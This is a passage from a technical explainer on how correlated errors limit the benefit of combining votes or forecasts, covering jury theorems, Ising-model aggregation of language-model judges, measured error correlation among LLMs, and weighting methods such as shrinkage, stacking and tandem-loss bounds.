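This limit on the average correlation between votes is 0.08 for voters who are right 70% of the time and 0.20 for voters who are right 90% of the time. Because the condition guarantees that voting helps under any pattern of dependence, it is strict, and many groups above the limit still benefit.

The pattern of dependence can matter more than the size of the correlation. Suppose two groups each have 1,001 voters who are right 70% of the time, and the correlation between any two voters' errors is 0.2. In the first group, everyone copies the same person on 20% of questions and votes independently on the rest. The majority is right on 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 = 94% of questions. In the second group, nobody copies, but 40% of the questions are misleading. Each voter is right 45% of the time on those and 87% of the time on the rest. The majority is wrong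 on almost every misleading question, so it is right only about 60% of the time, which is worse than a single voter.

Kaniovski (2008) proved a theorem in which positive correlation lowers the competence of a jury of equally competent members and negative correlation raises it. Enlarging a positively correlated jury can make it worse up to a certain size, after which further enlargement helps. Another theorem gives a family of distributions for which correlation has no effect.

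Boland and colleagues (1989) modeled voters who each follow an opinion leader with probability f and otherwise vote independently, with everyone having the same competence p. The majority of a large group remains almost certain to be right only if f is below the threshold 1 − 1/(2p), which is 0.29 for p = 0.7. When the leader is wrong, each of the other voters is right with probability (1 − f)p. Above the threshold this is less than 1/2, so the group adopts the leader's opinion whether it is right or wrong.

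### Independence and competence pull apart

Votes can be correlated even when secret ballots prevent voters from influencing one another. Jurors, for example, hear the same witnesses and sit in the same hot courtroom. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that such common causes undermine the classical theorems in a way that is hard to repair.

One source of correlation is the true answer. If guilt is easier to detect than innocence, learning that one juror was right makes it more likely that the defendant was guilty, and so more likely that the other jurors were right too. Holding the true answer fixed removes this correlation, which is why theorists often assume independence given the truth. But misleading evidence still affects all the jurors. To make independence plausible, the analyst also has to hold the evidence and every other common cause fixed.

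That makes the competence premise implausible. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security recording. Jurors may be right in most trials, but in trials with this evidence they will usually be wrong. The chapter's table of the dilemma comes to this:

| What the analyst holds fixed | Independent votes? | Competence always above 1/2? |
|---|---|---|
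| Nothing | Implausible | Plausible |
| The true answer | Implausible | Plausible |
| The true answer and all common causes | Plausible | Implausible |

The log-odds rule belongs in the middle row because it assumes the judges' votes are independent given the truth and weights each judge by their accuracy averaged over many problems. A judge who is right 90% of the time overall gets a weight of 2.20 on every question, even the kind that judge usually gets wrong.

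Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution is a weaker premise, *tendency to competence*, which requires a competence of 1/2 + *x* to be at least as common across problems as one of 1/2 − *x*, for every *x* above 0. If this holds and votes are independent given all their common causes, larger groups are still more reliable, but the probability of a correct majority generally converges to a value below 1. This limit is the probability that competence on a problem is above 1/2, plus half the probability that it is exactly 1/2. For example, if each voter is right 80% of the time on 70% of problems and 20% of the time on the others, a single voter is right 62% of the time and a very large group about 70%. The group of 1,001 that did worse than its members violates the premise, because its voters had a competence of 0.45 on 40% of questions but never one of 0.55.

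The argument is strongest for groups that work from shared material, such as a jury or several language models given the same prompt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a possible exception, in which each member generates new private evidence. If a hundred doctors each ran a separate test on the same patient, each test could add independent information, though a flaw common to all the tests would remain.

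### When the pattern of agreement is evidence

So far, dependence has only reduced the information in the votes. It can also add information if judges agree more often when one answer is true than when the other is. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, a conference poster by Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, gives an example with three judges, in which judges 2 and 3 tend to agree when the answer is no and disagree when it is yes.

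To put numbers on this, suppose all three judges are right 60% of the time, and judge 1 is independent of the others. The joint probabilities for judges 2 and 3 are:

| Votes of judges 2 and 3 | If the answer is no | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| One yes, one no | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Both yes | 0.35 | 0.25 |

If judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes, the majority vote is yes, and the independence rule gives yes a probability of 0.60. The true likelihoods are 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 for no and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 for yes, so the probability of yes is only 0.32. Each yes vote is evidence for yes on its own, but the two together are evidence for no, because both judges vote yes more often when the true answer is no (0.35) than when it is yes (0.25).

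The paper of the same name, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, gives the general rule. It uses the *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Code each vote J_j as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let y be the true answer. The probability of a set of votes is

$$P(J\mid Y=y)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}J_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}J_jJ_k\Big)$$

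Here h sets each judge's tendency to vote yes, and the couplings W set how strongly pairs of judges tend to vote yes together. Bayes' theorem gives log odds that are quadratic in the votes:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid J)}{P(Y=0\mid J)} = b_0+\sum_j a_jJ_j+\sum_{j<k}b_{jk}J_jJ_k$$

The a coefficients are the differences between the h values for yes and for no, and the b coefficients are the same differences between the couplings. In the three-judge example, each yes from judge 2 or judge 3 adds 4.34 to the log odds, but yes votes from both also subtract 6.63.

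If the couplings are the same for both answers, every b is zero and the rule is again a weighted vote, but the weights are generally not the log-odds weights. Each weight reflects how much the truth affects a judge's vote when the other judges' votes are held fixed, so a judge who mostly repeats others gets little weight.

#### Errors that never go away

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring the couplings between judges can greatly increase the error rate, even with an unlimited number of judges. In their simplest case, every judge votes yes half the time whichever answer is true, so a single vote gives no information about the answer. When the true answer is yes, most judges vote the same way, and that majority is as likely to be no as yes. When the true answer is no, the votes split about evenly. A rule that assumes independence falls back on the prior, so it is wrong half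 the time if the prior odds are even. With enough judges, a rule that checks only how lopsided the vote is makes almost no errors.

A second theorem covers judges who are individually better than chance. Suppose that about 30% of a large panel votes yes when the true answer is no. When the true answer is yes, 90% votes yes in four cases out of five, but in the fifth the judges fail together and only 10% votes yes. Each judge then votes yes for 74% of true yeses and 30% of true noes. With 100 judges and only 10 yes votes, the independence rule gives odds of more than 10³⁴ to 1 for no, although the answer is yes. If yes and no are equally common, it makes this error in 10% of all cases, however many judges vote. The optimal rule answers yes in these cases, because a true no would produce about 30% yes votes rather than 10%, and its error rate goes to zero as the panel grows.

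Shapley and Grofman's work in the 1980s showed that, under certain patterns of correlation, the best rule can count an additional yes vote as evidence for no. The theorems show that such patterns can exist, not that they are common. A rule that treats near-unanimous rejection as a sign of acceptance would also be dangerous if the judges' habits changed after it was fitted.

Dependence can also help when the judges' errors follow the same pattern for both answers. If three judges never err on the same question, for example, their majority is always right. But if every pair of judges has the same positive correlation, even the best rule may keep making errors however many judges vote. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, give each language model a hidden score for every question, made up of a part common to all the models and a part of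 its own. The model errs when its score falls below a threshold. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ > 0 and every model has accuracy α, the error of even the optimal rule approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 70% of the time, this floor is 5% at ρ = 0.1 and 20% at ρ = 0.4. On questions where the common part is low enough, most models are wrong, and nothing in the votes distinguishes such a question from an easy one with the opposite answer.

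#### Tests on six language-model judges

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their method with six judges: two Claude models, two Llama models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The judges had to decide whether a passage answered a question, whether an online comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. Each aggregation method estimated its parameters from the votes alone, without seeing correct answers, and the researchers then checked the results against human or benchmark labels. The figures are average accuracies over 20 random splits of the data:

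| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings for both answers | Ising, couplings that depend on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Most of the gain on relevance and toxicity came from modelling dependence at all. Letting the couplings differ between the two answers added two points each on relevance and toxicity and four on summaries. The table compares ways of combining votes, so it does not show whether the six judges together did better than the best one alone.

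The poster reports another run, with more judges, in which the couplings were usually stronger between models from the same company. For toxicity, they averaged 0.44 to 0.57 within companies and 0.30 across them. For summaries, the pattern was less regular, and DeepSeek's models were slightly less coupled to each other (0.098) than models from different companies were (0.111).

### Measured dependence among language models

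#### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both get wrong. They used results from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
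| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace agreed more than chance would predict, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. If this continues, models will become better judges as they improve, but also less independent of one another.

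Random guessing is a low baseline for this comparison. If 70% of all errors go to one tempting wrong option and 15% go to each of two others, two models that err separately will choose the same wrong option 53.5% of the time when both are wrong, even without copying each other or sharing training data. A tempting option harms the combined vote as much as copying would, because the errors are dependent given the true answer.

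With more than two options, the winner can depend on how the wrong votes are split. Suppose 40% of a large panel chooses the right answer out of four. If the errors are spread evenly, each wrong answer gets 20% and the right answer wins. If most of the errors go to one option, that option can get more than 40% and win.

#### A vote on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 language models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models' accuracy ranged from 0.577 to 0.905, and their majority vote scored 0.843. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though this figure would overstate the agreement if it includes questions that only one model missed.

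The majority vote was ten points more accurate than the average model (0.746) and beat 11 of the 15 models, although the researchers conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together. Correlated errors do explain why the vote fell so far short of perfection, since 15 independent models with these accuracies would have produced a correct majority on about 98% of the questions. The vote lost to the best model partly because every model's vote counted equally, even if its accuracy was below 0.6. In a two-way choice, log-odds weights would give the best model about seven times the weight of the weakest. The researchers did not try such weights, so their result does not rule out a better way of combining the answers.

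Some of the hardest questions illustrate how models' errors can have a common cause. Two were about a specific government resolution whose text was missing from the prompt, and another was about a court ruling too recent to be in the models' training data. For two more, the correct answer was "both" or "none", but the models tended to choose a concrete option.

#### Choosing models from different families

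A natural remedy is to pair models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, this rate is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The study covered 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets, and one way it judged what each model accepted was by applying simple classifiers to the model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

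The formula shows why the benefit of diversity is small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims when the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and the same 8.2% when it is 0.26. Halving each model's error rate to 10%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce shared errors to 4.2%. A less accurate partner from another family can therefore easily cancel the gain from diversity.

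Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They asked each model about pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a lower bound on shared errors.

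#### Nine judges, two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language-model judges from seven model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. The judges' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the most common human answer counted as correct.

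The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so by the effective-number formula, nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five judges were already equivalent to 1.96. All nine were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli also simulated a panel whose judges voted independently, using each judge's pattern of errors on easy, medium and hard items, and it was right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the real panel did worse than its best member, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% and 88.7% against 91.2%. Identifying the best member requires questions with known answers.

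Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Changing the wording and raising the sampling temperature made almost no difference. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

For comparison, Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the 100 human ones. These were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, about twice as many as the models provided but only about half of ten. Because the draws were independent for each item, the shortfall from ten came only from differences between items, some of which were harder or more ambiguous for everyone.

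Part of the measured dependence may also come from how the correct answer was chosen, since a model can be marked wrong on an ambiguous item for choosing a reading that many people share. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. The gain was small because the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so the weights were nearly equal. A method that estimates each judge's errors from the votes alone, assuming independence, lowered accuracy to 70.7%. Across four datasets, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. Weights computed from the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but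 did worse than a simple majority on another.

Kohli's conclusion that judges worth about 2.2 independent votes cannot yield a third under any weighting scheme is too strong as a general claim. The effective number of votes measures the precision of an equal-weight average, but the Ising theorems show that a rule that uses the pattern of agreement among judges can be nearly perfect when a weighted vote is not. Kohli's methods all gave each judge a separate weight or assumed independence, and none included terms for pairs of judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues gained seven or eight points over a weighted vote by including such terms, but with different tasks and a different panel. Nobody has yet shown how much these terms would improve the results on Kohli's data.

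## Learning the weights from limited data

Covariance-aware weights are the best possible if the analyst knows the true error covariance matrix. In practice the analyst has to estimate this matrix from past errors, and weights based on a poor estimate often do worse than a simple average.

### The cost of estimating weights

A covariance matrix for n members has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries, so ten members require 55 estimates and thirty require 465. Each estimate has sampling error, and inverting the matrix magnifies these errors when members are strongly correlated. For two members with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the diagonal entries of the inverse are 1/(1 − ρ²). If the true correlation is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.95, these entries are 10.3 instead of 5.3. The same error of 0.05 when the true correlation is zero changes them by only 0.25%.

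Suppose two members are equally precise, so that the best weight on each is one half, and the analyst estimates the weights from 20 past cases. The estimated weight has a standard error of 0.12 if the members' errors are independent and 0.51 if their correlation is 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, one of the two members gets a negative weight in about a third of samples.

How much accuracy this costs depends on the number of members and the number of past cases, T. Suppose the errors are normal, unbiased and independent from one case to the next. If V is the variance that the best weights would achieve, the standard theory of regression gives the expected variance with estimated weights:

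$$\text{Var} = V\cdot\frac{T-1}{T-n}$$

| Members | Entries in the matrix | Extra variance, 20 past cases | 40 past cases | 200 past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 15 | 27% | 11% | 2% |
| 10 | 55 | 90% | 30% | 5% |

The formula does not include the correlation between members. Strong correlation makes the weights unstable, but shifting weight between two members that nearly always agree hardly changes the combined estimate. This holds only if future errors have the same covariance matrix as past errors.

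Clemen and Winkler's extreme example combined four models into a forecast of −9.0% with only five past cases. For this example, the formula gives a variance four times that of the best weights.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists kept finding that simple averages of forecasts outperform combinations with sophisticated weights. James Stock and Mark Watson (2004), who combined forecasts of output growth in seven countries, called this the "forecast combination puzzle". It is a puzzle because a sophisticated method can choose equal weights, so in theory the best weights cannot do worse.

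Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis (2009), in *A simple explanation of the forecast combination puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to error in estimating the weights. If the best weights are equal, estimated weights differ from them only by noise, and using them raises the mean squared error by about the average squared distance between the two combined forecasts. By the formula above, the increase for two forecasts and 40 past cases is about 3%. Smith and Wallis called the effect small but sufficient to explain the puzzle. They also supported the common advice to ignore covariances when estimating weights, which leaves n variances to estimate instead of the whole covariance matrix.

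Their explanation is most convincing when the best weights are nearly equal. Graham Elliott (2011) addressed the size of the possible gain, which is often small even when the best weights are unequal. All the forecasts share the error that comes from events nobody could have foreseen, and no set of weights that sums to one can reduce that error.

The earlier estimators A, B and C have independent errors with variances of 1, 1 and 4. Combining them with equal weights gives a variance of 0.667 and the best weights give 0.444, so estimated weights do better than equal weights on average once there are more than seven past cases. If the three also share an unforeseeable error with a variance of 4, the best weights stay the same, but the combined variances rise to 4.667 and 4.444. The largest possible reduction in variance falls from 33% to 5%, and the break-even point rises from 7 past cases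 to 43, which take almost 11 years to collect with quarterly data.

### Weak tests and persistent errors

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. They argue that the usual tests of forecast accuracy can rarely detect the advantage of better weights. They simulated a series in which each value depends on the two before it, and combined two models that each used only one of those values. When the best weight on the first model was 0.25, a test comparing equal weights with estimated ones detected the difference less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000 observations.

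They traced the problem to the standard procedure of fitting each model separately and then fitting the weights. Near the best weights, small changes in the weights barely affect accuracy, so the difference between two combinations shrinks faster than the tests assume. In another simulation, where the best weights were close to equal, the usual test detected the difference in 1% of data sets, even with 5,000 observations, while a test with corrected thresholds detected it in 65%.

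Their remedy is to fit the models' parameters and the weights together, in one step. They tried this on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index, using two models of changing volatility. The score is the average logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the actual return, so higher is better:

| Combination | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.3481 |
| Weights fitted after the models | 3.3459 |
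| Models and weights fitted together | 3.3596 |

The gain from fitting everything together was statistically significant and equivalent to raising the density given to each day's return by about 1%. Frazier and colleagues prove that this approach does better in large samples, but it has to estimate everything at once even when data are scarce. It also cannot be used when the members are human experts, or commercial AI models whose parameters the analyst cannot change. The error introduced by estimating weights can explain why equal weights often have the lower error, as they did against the weights fitted second in this example. Weak tests cannot explain this, although they do explain why studies rarely find a significant advantage for fitted weights.

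Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, point out that the errors of combined forecasts often persist from one period to the next. They reexamined the airline passenger forecasts that Bates and Granger combined in 1969. The two methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188 over the 12 months of 1953, and their average had 150. The average's errors had a correlation of about 0.54 from one month to the next. Adding half of the previous month's error to each new average lowered the mean squared error to 103, a larger improvement than the original combination achieved.

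The usual estimate of the weights treats each past case as independent evidence, so it is inefficient when errors are autocorrelated. Liu and Vasnev therefore estimate the weights and the autocorrelation together. They report that correcting for autocorrelation made estimated optimal weights competitive where those weights had performed poorly.

The benefit depends heavily on what the forecaster knows when making the forecast. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, adding half the previous error to the mean forecast lowered the typical error by about 15% for unemployment, output and industrial production one quarter ahead, leaving out the pandemic years. But participants submit their forecasts before the previous quarter's error is known. When Liu and Vasnev used only errors already known by then, the best correction lowered the error by 1% for unemployment and by almost nothing for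 the other series. For the airline forecasts, the factor of one half is close to the persistence measured in the same 12 months, which also makes the correction look more effective than it is.

### Rules that estimate less

Equal weights need no past data, so they are a good choice when there are few past cases per member. They are exactly right if the members are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation, and nearly right if these conditions roughly hold. However, they give a bad member as much influence as a good one.

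Inverse-variance weights use each member's past accuracy but leave out the covariances. When the members may be biased, an analyst replaces each variance with the mean squared error, which adds the squared bias. This rule gives less weight to inaccurate members but does not correct for several members making the same mistake.

*Non-negative weights* use the whole estimated matrix Ŝ but do not allow any member to count against the others:

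$$\min_w\; w^{\top}\hat S\,w \qquad \text{with } w_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_i w_i=1$$

A standard optimisation routine finds the non-negative weights, often setting some to exactly zero. The combined estimate then always lies within the range of its members, so four positive forecasts cannot produce a result such as −9.0%. However, requiring non-negative weights loses any gain from subtracting a shared error. In the earlier example of two forecasts with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8, non-negative weights use only the first forecast, so the variance is 1 instead of 0.8. Non-negative weights are preferable when the analyst does not trust the estimated correlations enough to rely on negative weights.

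*Shrinkage* pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one before calculating the covariance-aware weights. A common version, by Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf (2004), uses

$$\hat S_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\hat S + \lambda\, m\, I$$

where m is the average of the members' estimated variances, I is the identity matrix and λ is between 0 and 1. The simpler matrix, mI, gives every member the same variance and no correlation, so λ = 1 produces equal weights. For the same two forecasts with a correlation of 0.8, m is 2.5:

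| λ | Weight on the first | Weight on the second | Variance if the estimated matrix is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | −0.14 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.05 |

Ledoit and Wolf's formula sets λ from the data, shrinking more when the estimated entries are noisy and less when the matrix clearly differs from the simple one. Shrinking towards equal weights suits ensembles with many members of similar accuracy, but not those in which one member is far better than the rest.

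### Stacking

All these rules need honest estimates of the members' errors. A model that has memorised its training data has no error there, so weights based on training errors would give it everything. *Stacking*, which David Wolpert proposed in 1992, uses predictions for cases that the model has not seen. A typical version has four steps:

1. Split the data into, say, five parts.
2. Train every member on four parts and record its predictions for the fifth. Repeat this until each part has been left out once.
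3. Choose the weights that make the combined predictions best on the recorded cases.
4. Train every member again on all the data and combine their predictions with those weights.

With squared error and non-negative weights, the third step is the minimisation above, applied to the held-out errors. Stacking assumes that future cases resemble the held-out ones. It does not require any member to be the true model or the members' errors to be independent, because shared errors show up in the combined predictions. With a time series, the analyst should train on earlier data and predict later data, or the weights will reflect information a forecaster would not have had. Stacking is preferable to equal weights when the members differ in accuracy and there are enough held-out cases to estimate the n − 1 weights reliably.

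### Combining estimates of software effort

Software managers combine estimates of how much work a project will take from experts, from similar past projects, from formulas and from AI models. Ihsine and Ihsine (2026), in *Governed Human–AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty*, simulated four such estimators. They fixed the bias and typical error of each one and raised the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.8 by giving them a shared component. In each of 30 runs, they fitted the weights on 2,500 tasks and tested them on another 10,000. The table gives the mean absolute error:

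| Rule | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single estimator | 1.063 | 1.065 | 1.063 | 1.064 |
| Equal weights | 0.635 | 0.931 | 1.050 | 1.152 |
| Weights based on past squared error | 0.615 | 0.902 | 1.017 | 1.115 |
| Non-negative weights | 0.615 | 0.889 | 0.980 | 1.046 |

Weights based on past squared error beat the best single estimator by 42.2% when errors were independent, but this gain fell to 15.4%, 4.4% and finally −4.8% as the correlation rose. Averaging four equally precise estimators with a correlation of 0.8 is equivalent to averaging only 1.18 independent ones, which would reduce the typical error by about 8%. In the simulation, that reduction was too small to make up for including the weaker estimators. Non-negative weights shifted toward the better estimators and still beat the best one by 1.7% at a correlation of 0.8.

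With 2,500 past tasks and four members, estimating the weights adds about 0.1% to the variance. The simulation therefore tests the effect of ignoring correlation but provides little evidence about scarce data. In this setting, the advice to ignore covariances is clearly wrong.

In another simulation, the standard deviation of the AI estimator's error fell from 2.0 to 0.9 over 20 rounds of 250 tasks, while the other estimators stayed the same. Weights based on squared errors in the previous four rounds gave a typical error 4.6% lower than equal weights did. Using more rounds would make the weights steadier but slower to adjust to the improvement.

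*When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (Ihsine and Ihsine, 2026), a second study by the same researchers, used real projects and much less data. Its four data sets contain 63 to 499 completed projects each. The researchers trained three models on each data set: a regression on project size, an average of the three most similar projects, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They repeated the test on 100 random splits, using 70% of the projects to train the models and choose the weights from held-out errors, and the other 30% for testing. The correlations between the three models' errors ranged from 0.54 to 0.97.

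One data set, Kitchenham, also records an estimate that people made before each of its 145 projects. This estimate was far better than the models', and combining it with them made it worse. The error in the table is the average absolute difference between the logarithms of the estimated and actual effort:

| Rule | Average weight on the human estimate | Error | Change from the human estimate alone |
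|---|---|---|---|
| Human estimate alone | 1 | 0.239 | – |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.455 | +90% |
| Weights based on past squared error | 0.61 | 0.318 | +33% |
| Non-negative weights | 0.90 | 0.250 | +4.5% |
| Covariance-aware weights | 0.89 | 0.256 | +7% |
| Covariance-aware weights with shrinkage | 0.85 | 0.257 | +7.5% |

An error of 0.239 means that the estimate was typically off by a factor of about 1.27, and 0.455 means a factor of 1.58.

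Low correlation between members' errors helps little when the other members are much less accurate than the best one. The models' errors had a correlation of only 0.31 to 0.34 with the human errors, but the weights in the table imply that each model's mean squared error was almost five times that of the human estimate. At that ratio, even the best weights would reduce the squared error by only about 2%. The same figures imply that equal weights should raise the root mean squared error by about 68%, and the observed increase was 67%.

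On the other three data sets, every rule had a lower average error than the best single model, by between 1.3% and 8.6%. None of these reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero after correcting for overlap between the random splits. The pattern is still consistent with estimated weights being less accurate when training data are scarce. On Maxwell, the smallest data set, with about 44 projects for training, equal weights reduced average error by 8.6% and covariance-aware weights by only 2.8%. On the largest, with about 350, all five rules reduced it by between 1.3% and 1.6%.

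Random splits also allow a model to learn from later projects and predict earlier ones. The researchers could check this on one data set by training on 58 projects completed by 1986 and testing on 19 completed in the next two years. Equal weights did 1.6% worse than the best single model, and non-negative weights did 5.7% better. A test on 19 projects is weak evidence, but a manager would also have to predict later projects from earlier ones. The Ihsines work for a company whose software implements the decision framework that the simulation was designed to test, although neither study's results on combining estimates particularly favour it.

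### Bayesian stacking and its online version

The rules so far combine single numbers. *Bayesian stacking*, from the paper by Yao and colleagues, combines whole forecast distributions. It chooses non-negative weights that sum to one and maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\sum_{k} w_k\,p(y_i \mid M_k, D_{-i})$$

where D₋ᵢ is the data without case i, so each model forecasts a case that it was not trained on. Refitting every model N times would take too long, so the method approximates these forecasts from a single fit.

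For the fair coin, with candidate models that give heads a probability of 0.42 and 0.6, BMA typically puts nearly all its weight on the 0.42 model after 1,000 flips. Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined forecast match the observed share of heads. Its weight on the 0.42 model averages 0.56, with a standard error of 0.09, so the combined forecast is close to one half. With only 100 flips, the standard error is 0.28, so stacking's weights are unreliable.

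Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, adapted stacking to data that arrive one observation at a time. BMA is easy to run this way. If p_k is the probability that model k gave to the latest observation and p̄ is the probability that the combined forecast gave to it, each BMA weight changes by

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k\,\frac{p_k}{\bar p}$$

One of the methods for online stacking makes a smaller, differently shaped change, and then rescales the weights to sum to one:

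$$w_k \leftarrow w_k\,\exp\!\left(\eta\,\frac{p_k}{\bar p}\right)$$

The step size η is a small number such as 0.01. If the combined forecast matches the true distribution, the average of p_k/p̄ is 1 for every model. The updates then change all the weights equally, and rescaling cancels the change, so the mixture is stable. But BMA's weights keep moving towards the single closest model even when the mixture matches the true distribution.

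Waxman and colleagues show that online stacking is mathematically the same as a known investment problem. Each model corresponds to a share whose price is multiplied each day by the probability the model gave to that day's outcome. Stacking corresponds to trading every day to keep a fixed proportion of the money in each share. BMA corresponds to dividing the money at the start and never trading, so the best share eventually makes up almost the whole portfolio.

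This comparison also gives a guarantee for BMA that does not need a true model. If an investor divides money equally among K shares, the portfolio is always worth at least 1/K of what it would have been worth if invested entirely in the best share. Similarly, the total log loss of BMA with equal priors exceeds that of the best single model by at most ln K (2.7 for 15 models), however long the series. Online stacking's excess loss over the best fixed mixture has no such constant limit and can grow with the length of the series, although more slowly than the series itself. But the best mixture can beat the best model by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the series. For the fair coin, the log loss of the 0.42 model exceeds that of a perfect mixture by about 13 per 1,000 flips.

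Waxman and colleagues tested both methods on regressions with 15 variables that all affect the outcome. When the list contained 15 models with one variable each, none of them true, stacking did much better than BMA over 5,000 observations. When the list included the true model, BMA did best and stacking was close behind. If it is unclear which situation applies, they suggest running both methods and averaging their forecasts with a second layer of BMA. The total log loss is then at most ln K + ln 2 above that of the best single model.

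Stacking can still do poorly when data are limited. In a test on S&P 500 returns with 100 volatility models and roughly 1,000 days, two stacking algorithms had a median log score of 3.46 and BMA had 3.44, but a more cautious stacking algorithm had only 3.31. Waxman and colleagues attribute the low score to the series being short relative to the number of models. On data from a robot arm whose conditions changed over time, BMA scored 0.61, the simple update above scored 0.56, and a stacking algorithm that gradually gives old data less weight scored 0.73. These results support stacking in general when no model is true, but the choice of algorithm can matter as much as the choice between stacking and BMA.

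### Weighting by tandem loss

For votes, the counterpart of a covariance is the *tandem loss*, the probability that two members are wrong on the same case. If L_ij is the tandem loss of members i and j, with each member's own error rate on the diagonal, a good set of weights makes this sum small:

$$\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j L_{ij}$$

The reason is that a weighted majority vote can be wrong only if the members that are wrong on a case have a total weight W of at least one half, which makes 4W² at least 1. The probability of a wrong vote is therefore at most four times the average of W², and the average of W² is the sum above. If an analyst codes each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the tandem losses are also the average products of the members' errors, so minimising the sum applies the non-negative rule to votes.

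Suppose that members A, B and C are each wrong in 20% of cases, B is a copy of A, and C's errors are independent of theirs. The tandem loss, the rate at which two members are both wrong, is 0.20 for A and B and 0.04 for either of them with C. The weighted sum of tandem losses is smallest, at 0.12, when C has half the weight and A and B share the other half. These weights sensibly treat the two copies as one member, but the bound is loose. It limits the error rate to four times the sum, or 48%, while the actual rate is about 20%.

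A version by Andrés Masegosa and colleagues (2020) allows for the fact that the analyst must estimate the tandem losses from m held-out cases. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error rate of the weighted vote is at most

$$4\left(\frac{\sum_{ij} w_iw_j\hat L_{ij}}{1-\lambda/2}+\frac{2\,\text{KL}(w,\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{\lambda(1-\lambda/2)\,m}\right)$$

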